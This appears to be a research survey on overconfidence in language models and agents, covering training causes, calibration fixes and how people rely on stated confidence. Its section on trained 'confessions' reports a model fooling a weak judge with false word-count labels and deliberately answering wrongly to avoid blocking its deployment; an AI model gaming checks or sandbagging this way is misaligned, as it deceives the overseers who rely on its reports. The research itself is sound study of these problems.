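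The classic evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint. They compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options A, B, C and D with how often those options were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the same model was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. The charts cover only one model and show token probabilities rather than written percentages.

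Later comparisons of open models suggest that calibration worsens during preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. That fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. Moon found that overconfidence also rose after preference training in four open training recipes. On multiple-choice questions, it was 9.3 percentage points higher than after supervised fine-tuning. Both results are correlations, since the training stages also differ in their data.

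Some of the miscalibration from preference training may be superficial. Kadavath and colleagues' preference-trained model looked miscalibrated until they adjusted its temperature, a single setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. But the same kind of correction did less for a DPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), lowering its calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113. Preference training evidently did more to that model than make its probabilities uniformly more extreme.

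Even a perfectly calibrated pretrained model can write text that sounds too sure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model that gives each date a small probability is well calibrated, because each date is rarely right, but the reader sees only the one date it wrote.

Kalai and colleagues show that errors like this follow from calibration itself. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses an old statistical result that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be new. A model can't infer an unseen birthday from a pattern, so if it is calibrated and answers anyway, it will mostly be wrong.

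This theory has been criticised for how it defines a fact. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala treats a statement as a fact only if it could appear in the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something true that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this problem by dividing plausible statements into valid ones and errors, but it must assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, which should lead models to make more of them.

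### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people choosing the better of two responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores replace human judgement while the main model trains. The main model can therefore learn any bias in those scores.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score responses higher for stating more confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. The numbers were random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in that number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, even when the response was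 the worse one in its original pair.

Nothing else in the text differed, so this is a controlled experiment on the reward models. The result is slightly strange because their training data rarely contain confidence scores. The models probably generalised from a preference for confident wording, which may come from the human raters who made the comparisons and who tend to dislike hedges.

It is harder to establish whether the preference reaches the main model. Leng and colleagues report that reinforcement learning worsened calibration, but in their own results for Llama3-8B, the ordinary procedure reduced calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons. Calibration can improve even as confidence rises, if accuracy improves enough. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident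 at every level, which is likely with numbers this high, its mean confidence must also have risen slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%.

Leng and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison in which only the reward model differed. They trained two further versions of each main model on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One version used the ordinary reward model, and the other used one they had adjusted to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. When the models answered without reasoning first, ECE was lower with the adjusted reward model in all 12 combinations of model and question set. On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B's ECE was 0.12 with the adjusted reward model and 0.22 with the ordinary one, while accuracy was 77% with both.

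With the ordinary reward model, stated confidence also became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When Llama3-8B answered directly, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets. On science questions, it had scored 0.61 before reinforcement learning and 0.65 after training on prompts that never asked for a confidence score. So the harm was greatest when the reward model could reward a high number directly. These results from two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, are good experimental evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence. How much overconfidence it causes in commercial training depends on how often models are asked to state their confidence during that training, which developers don't usually disclose.

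### Tests that make guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues' second argument is that models still guess after post-training because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero.

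A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1 - p),$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

This is the rule for declining to answer from earlier, with $L$ in place of $k$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. Answering then loses 0.2 points on average at 70% confidence and gains 0.2 at 80%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip: a penalty of 2 puts the cut-off at 67%.)

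Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests software repair. A coding agent that reports it can't fix a bug gets zero there, so submitting a doubtful patch can't lower its score.

Whether such scoring actually made models overconfident is a separate question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment with four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who compared the two versions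 by accuracy would therefore choose the one without abstention, which gave about three times as many wrong answers. The other three models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker for Claude Opus 4.5.

That experiment shows convincingly that scoring by accuracy can penalize a worthwhile fix. It changes the prompt and the scoring but not the training, so it does not show that leaderboards affect how finished models behave. Such an effect is plausible, since developers choose data and methods partly by benchmark results.

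Right-or-wrong scoring can explain why a model rarely says "I don't know", but not why it states high percentages. A guess marked "30% sure" gets the same score as the same guess marked "95% sure", so the scoring encourages the model to answer but doesn't push the stated percentage up. High percentages need another cause, such as biased reward models.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem will remain even if better models eventually know nearly everything, as some critics expect. Some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, and guessing on those will still be rewarded. False answers are inevitable only if a model has to answer, although some people think no language model can avoid them. A system that had a list of known answers and a calculator, and declined every other question, would never be wrong.

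Kalai and colleagues expect new benchmarks that penalise mistakes to have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for mistakes in each question, so that a model could guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. They concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" gives no credit for a well-chosen hedge.

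The most serious difficulty is that current models respond poorly to stated penalties for wrong answers. The four leading models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all of them scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. To investigate why, Moon showed small open models their own earlier answers, along with the probability that each was correct, and asked them whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the confidence threshold for answering exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Because they had been given the probabilities, poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this result.

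This result is evidence against stating penalties as a quick remedy, but weaker evidence against using them as a test, since the test is meant to expose models that guess too much. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on stated thresholds, and the model still didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Like an exam scored this way, the training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that this reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single answer.

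A small example makes the mechanism clear. Suppose a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each is right exactly that often. If it picks answers with those probabilities, its expected reward is

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38.$$

If the model always gives the first answer, its expected reward is 0.5. Training therefore moves it towards giving that answer every time. Someone who then measures the model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree will get 100%, although it is still right only half the time.

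Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training of this kind does make models far too confident in wrong answers. They also argue mathematically that improving accuracy and improving calibration require conflicting changes to a model's parameters. The conflict can't be absolute, since Xuan and colleagues' reward improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested the effect of rewards more directly, by varying how the reward depended on a model's stated confidence. Rewards designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence tended to produce that bias. This shows that a reward can determine the direction of the error, but not that the usual reward for correctness does, because that reward ignores stated confidence.

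Researchers have given more attention to the effect on abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model declines to answer, asks for more information or expresses uncertainty.

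In their headline result, two models trained for reasoning, a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. But both learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so the drop isn't direct evidence about the effect of training on checkable rewards. Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, provides better evidence. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised its rate of abstention, and the final stage, on checkable rewards, lowered it. The results were similar in a larger version of the model. Still, this is one training recipe, and its stages always came in the same order.

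Reasoning models often detect that a question can't be answered but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, so a supervisor who sees only the final answer can miss that doubt. Some models also made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models detect internally when a problem can't be solved but don't decline to answer.

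Post-training can also make models more cautious in some ways. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made Tulu 3 abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, although Moon, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that its confident errors grew from stage to stage. These findings are compatible because a model can learn to recognise questions with false premises while becoming surer of its wrong answers to ordinary ones. Moon and colleagues also cite 2026 studies in which later training made confidence more useful in some cases and less useful in others. How readily newer versions of Claude decline to answer has also both increased and decreased, but their training details aren't public, so these changes can't be traced to any one stage.

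### Causes that arise during a task

An agent may also become overconfident while it works, however it was trained. It could anchor on a finished draft, assuming the draft is right and adjusting too little when it finds problems. A context that fills up with the agent's own plans and partial successes could have a similar effect. To separate these causes from training, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only its context.

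Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before and after a software repair, and attributed the reviewers' failure to judge the patch better after seeing it to anchoring. But a patch also gives reviewers real information, and the differences between the two sets of estimates were small enough to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate fell from 99% before the work to 77% with the patch in view, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. A stricter test would be to give the same reviewer equally faulty patches, some tidy and some messy, and see whether the tidy ones got higher estimates.

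The evidence that a longer context inflates confidence is also weak. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident during a long repair, but Li and colleagues found that their research agents became less confident towards the end of a run. In both studies, the agents learned more as the context grew, so the changes in confidence can't be attributed to length alone.

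Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length by cutting off the same model's reasoning at different points, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, before making it answer. With more reasoning, s1.1 answered more questions correctly, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same trend, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. So longer reasoning can make the same model less cautious. Training may still be the underlying cause, because a model that has learned to work towards a definite answer gets closer to one when it has more tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives another reason to expect poor calibration after long reasoning. In its theory, a model is calibrated only if it can predict how likely its possible answers are before it starts to write, which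 it often can't do when the answer depends on pages of working.

An agent might also anchor on its own earlier confidence. Matsnev compared two versions of an agent that differed only in whether past confidence scores and explanations stayed in context. On the household tasks, the published averages imply that keeping them raised the agent's F1 score for asking for clarification of incomplete requests by about a quarter. If the old scores mainly kept the agent from revising its first impression, F1 should have fallen. However, the comparison only measures when agents ask for clarification, so their calibration could have worsened unnoticed.

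Xuan and colleagues' comparison of tools is the experiment that best separates the effect of the task from the effect of training. Even before further training, a search tool made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while a code interpreter made it less confident. The material an agent reads while it works is evidently enough to raise or lower its confidence.

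## What makes stated confidence more accurate?

A supervisor can improve an agent's stated confidence without retraining the model, which only a developer can do. The simplest method corrects percentages that are generally too high or too low, and needs only a record of the confidence the agent stated and whether it succeeded. Other methods can also help to separate successes from failures, but they need the token probabilities from each run or access to the model's weights.

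### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Platt scaling fits a curve to past results and uses it to convert each new percentage into a more realistic one. It works in four steps:

1. Collect past tasks, each with a stated confidence $c$ and an outcome $y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure).
2. Convert each confidence to log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1.
3. Choose the two numbers $a$ and $b$ that make the recorded outcomes most probable under the corrected confidence
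$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}.$$
4. Put the agent's next stated confidence through the same formula.

Take the agent from the ten-task example, which succeeded on 60% of the tasks it rated at 90% and on 40% of those it rated at 60%. The fit gives $a \approx 0.45$ and $b \approx -0.59$. The curve turns 90% into 60% and 60% into 40%, and if the agent later states 80%, the corrected figure is 51%. (Ten tasks are far too few for a real fit.)

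The average comes into line because of $b$. If the corrected figures averaged more than the success rate, a lower $b$ would fit the outcomes better, so at the best fit the errors cancel:

$$\sum_i (y_i - q_i) = 0.$$

As long as $a$ is positive, a higher stated confidence always gives a higher corrected one. The ranking therefore stays the same, and so does this agent's AUROC of 0.60.

A supervisor can also change the prompt, but the bug-finding prompt in the software-repair study lowered calibration error less than Platt scaling did and cost more to run.

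In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested temperature scaling, a simpler correction with no $b$. They measured an agent's confidence by the token probabilities in its last step. On the science questions of GPQA, temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.14 and left AUROC at 0.61. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell only from 0.69 to 0.44, probably because temperature scaling can move a confidence figure towards 50% but never past it. Judging by the published scores, the agents answered only about one question in ten correctly on this exam, while their corrected confidence still averaged slightly more than 50%. Platt scaling can bring confidence below 50% because $b$ shifts the whole curve.

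### Using the whole trajectory

Zhang, Xiong and Wu developed Holistic Trajectory Calibration in January 2026. It fits the same kind of curve as Platt scaling, but to 48 measurements of the run instead of one stated figure:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)}}.$$

Most of the measurements come from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. They cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, and how high it was in the first and last steps. Others describe the run's structure, such as its number of steps. If two runs end with equal confidence but one began with a low-confidence choice of search, this method can rank one above the other, while Platt scaling would have to treat them alike.

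The researchers tested the method on eight sets of tasks, from trivia to GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. The agents called tools by writing Python code and ran on models that release token probabilities, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows results for three of the sets, using a version of the method that drops measurements of little value.

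| | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

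The method improved both calibration and discrimination. On GPQA, the gain in AUROC is useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, almost all of the gain came from bringing the overall level of stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. Stating 10% for every question there would have given a Brier score of about 0.09, roughly the same as the method's 0.090.

The most useful measurements were mostly about the first and last steps for GPQA, but were spread across the run for the SimpleQA trivia questions. The simple curve also made smaller and steadier errors than neural networks when both were fitted to only 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs. This matters because few supervisors have thousands of runs with known outcomes.

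A curve fitted to one set of tasks sometimes works on another. A curve fitted to SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, than a curve fitted to HotpotQA itself (ECE of 0.070 against 0.082). But the SimpleQA curve did much worse on GPQA than a curve fitted to GPQA (0.304 against 0.102).

The curve fitted on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, transferred poorly to Humanity's Last Exam. ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a curve fitted directly, but the ranking was just as good, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644. Zhang, Xiong and Wu attribute the failure to differences in how agents reason about the two kinds of question, but if that were the full explanation, the ranking should have suffered too. A simpler explanation is that agents get far more MMLU-Pro questions right, so the curve predicted far too many successes. If so, refitting $b$ alone on a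 modest number of new results would correct most of the error.

The researchers also fitted one general curve to seven of the sets and tested it on GAIA. It had a better ECE than a curve fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 that results from stating 50% every time.

The method won't work with models whose developers withhold token probabilities. It also doesn't use the agent's written confidence, which did better than token-based measures at the end of the web-research runs. Adding written confidence to the 48 measurements seems an obvious next step.

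### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the usual reward for checkable answers so that stated confidence counts. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it and a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

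$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

At 90% confidence, the reward is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$ for a right answer and $0 - 0.81 = -0.81$ for a wrong one. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, so the model gets less reward when it is right but loses less when it is wrong.

To find the best confidence to state, let $p$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$p\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) + (1-p)\left(-q^2\right) = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

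The subtracted term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the model's average reward is highest, at $p^2$, when it states the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27. More accurate answers can still earn more, because $p^2$ rises with $p$. Stating 80% for an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average.

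Some other penalties for bad confidence lack this property. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated as 50%, would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

The same squared-error reward roughly halved the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' small search agent. This is consistent with the derivation, which identifies the best behaviour but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. For any fixed stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, so a model that has learned to state very low confidence gains little reward from being right.

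Accuracy did not noticeably drop in Damani and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with background paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
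| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination in the one small model tested. Although limited to that model, the second row is better evidence about the causes of overconfidence than the abstention studies, because it isolates the effect of the usual reward for correctness. On the other sets, that reward raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed.

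The change in reward mattered more than the written analysis. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness alone to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results were less impressive in mathematics. RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model trained to rate the answers matched it on ECE and was better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

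### Predicting the outcome from each step

RLCR scores one confidence figure against one finished answer. A supervisor watching a long run would rather know, at each step, whether the run is going to succeed. Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a way to train for this. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, writes the chance of final success with every action and attempts each task six times. When an attempt ends with outcome $Y$ (1 or 0), every confidence $c$ stated along the way earns

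$$1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

If the agent stated 70% confidence on its third step, that step earns 0.91 if the attempt succeeds and 0.51 if it fails. Success earns a separate reward, so the total resembles RLCR's reward applied to every step. Hathidara scored steps against the final outcome because many actions can be reasonable at any point, and it is hard to label each one right or wrong.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, four versions of this training cut ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that gain came from learning that the agent usually fails. Its mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always stating 5.7% confidence would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054 for the trained versions.

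Discrimination also improved. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks.

AUROC can rise just because an agent has learned which tasks are easy, so Hathidara also compared successes and failures on the same task. Training made no detectable difference to this comparison, with AUROC over the first three steps at 0.61 before and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. The agent had learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. This is partly due to the training data. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down on every step of every attempt, and there is no successful attempt for comparison.

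In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones over the first three steps, with AUROC rising by 0.07, but the gain disappeared when measured over the whole run. In ALFWorld, failed attempts tend to go on longer, so the trained confidence adds little late in a run. Over all steps, the number of steps taken predicted the outcome at least as well as the trained confidence did.

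### Making hedges match internal confidence

Most work on hedges aims for faithfulness to the model's internal confidence, not for a match with accuracy.

The simplest approach needs only a prompt. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this with the model's internal confidence, measured as the share of 20 further answers that agreed with the claim. For example, if "possibly born in 1961" scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 18 of the 20 answers agree, the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness score is 0.6. The paper averaged these scores with equal weight for each level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. When not asked to express uncertainty, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54.

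A MetaFaith prompt tells the model that it is very good at recognizing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On obscure trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a plain request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with the MetaFaith prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. A prompt with only the advice on hedging achieved roughly two-thirds of the gain for GPT-4o-mini and half for Gemini, although Liu, Yona and colleagues call the language about self-awareness crucial. People preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the plain request in 83% of comparisons. They may have been judging tone as much as information, since Liu and Cohan found that this kind of prompt makes different hedges correspond to more similar levels of confidence.

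Fine-tuning requires access to the weights but has a larger effect. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, hedged each answer according to how many of the others agreed with it, and trained the model on the hedged answers. Faithfulness on trivia rose from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B, while accuracy fell by no more than about three percentage points on any of three question sets.

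Some of the resulting sentences are odd. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". That was its best guess, but most readers would take it as a denial. On the trivia test, 54% of its answers were marked "impossible" or "almost impossible", when declining to answer would have been clearer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (June 2026) first trained a model to give each sentence a faithful confidence score, with extra weight on good attempts in which the model had also judged its own faithfulness well. Another model then rewrote the scores as hedges to suit the reader. On a revised version of the faithfulness score, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with numbers and 0.82 with hedges, averaged over ten question sets, although it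 had trained on only one. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a MetaFaith prompt.

In the same tests, the earlier methods appeared to reduce accuracy more than their developers had reported. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 55% originally, 51% with MetaFaith, 38% after fine-tuning with Eikema and colleagues' method, and 57% with the new method.

Some evidence suggests that training can also bring hedges closer to accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, but a fine-tuned model's hedges estimated confidence better than written percentages did on one set of factual questions.

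### Training models to confess

A report of finished work rarely contains a percentage or a hedge to correct, so OpenAI tried having the model write a second report. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" on request after its answer. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts or difficult judgements along the way. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

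In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI had deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting, and the model learned during training to fool it with these labels. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a fault is easier than defending a lie, and that a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can find every fault in an answer.

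Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

A confession can improve discrimination by helping a supervisor tell sound work from work with a hidden fault, but it contains no probability, so it can't be well or badly calibrated in the usual sense. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference because the model seldom confessed falsely before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit a definite failure instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, where the model had a reason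 to do badly on purpose because a score above 50% would stop its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why it gave them.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions for work reports, because many of the overclaims in OverclaimBench probably came from gaps the model hadn't noticed. A confession also covers only the model's last answer and the requirements the model itself lists, so it may omit a requirement the model overlooked while working. FaithDetector doesn't depend on the agent noticing its gaps, because it checks the report against the agent's records.

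## How do people respond to a model's stated confidence?

Accurate confidence helps a supervisor only if it changes what they accept and check. Nearly all experiments on this use question answering, where a person reads one answer and decides whether to believe it. In one set of studies, people reviewed an agent's work, but the controlled test still used questions with a right answer and varied how the screen presented the work rather than how confident the agent sounded.

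### Readers trust an answer without a hedge

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, the share rose to 65%, and six of the nine models used emphatic phrases more often than hedges. Across all the prompts, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Those models are long obsolete, so these rates are out of date, but the paper's experiments with readers remain more relevant.

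In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 people to play a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Players saw each question with only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin about 10% of the time when the opening was hedged, and nearly 90% of the time when it was either emphatic or plain, as in "The answer is". Readers evidently treat a plain statement as a confident one, which matters for agents because a report like "Done" contains no hedge.

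### Early overconfidence has lasting effects

Three new groups of 25 players saw Marvin's full answers in 50 rounds and learned the result after each one. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In one group, Marvin was always emphatic when right and always hedged when wrong, and players made the right choice in 97% of rounds.

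For the other groups, five of the first 20 answers broke this pattern. Players who saw five emphatic wrong answers did not fully recover. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those early rounds and only 86% of the time in the last 30, although Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable by then. Players who saw five hedged right answers recovered fully, going from 66% to 98%.

Early on, players accepted 81% of the overconfident Marvin's emphatic answers, although only 66% were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but the best strategy under the game's scoring was to accept all of them, because accepting an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average.

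The later losses probably came mostly from too little trust. By then every emphatic answer was right and every hedged one wrong, so players could lose points only by looking up an emphatic answer or accepting a hedged one. This group accepted about 9% of hedged answers, which would explain four or five of the 14 points lost if half the later answers were hedged. Players would have lost the rest by looking up correct answers they no longer trusted. The groups were small, though, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude spammers.

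### Raters mark hedged answers down

Zhou and colleagues also examined hedging in the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases were also slightly rarer in the preferred responses (2.72% against 2.95%), so raters seem to have favoured plain statements over displays of certainty.

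These differences are small, and some hedged responses may have lost because they were worse answers. A test of a reward model trained on such comparisons better isolates the effect of wording, because the researchers varied the opening words on a fixed set of questions about capitals. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained to maximize those scores would learn to stop hedging, and readers would then take its plain statements as confident.

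### Explanations make readers surer but not better judges

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge a model's accuracy from a full explanation rather than an opening phrase. In their study, 301 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia. The table compares the readers' estimates with the models' internal confidence, measured from token probabilities.

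| | GPT-3.5: ECE | AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4o: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal confidence | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

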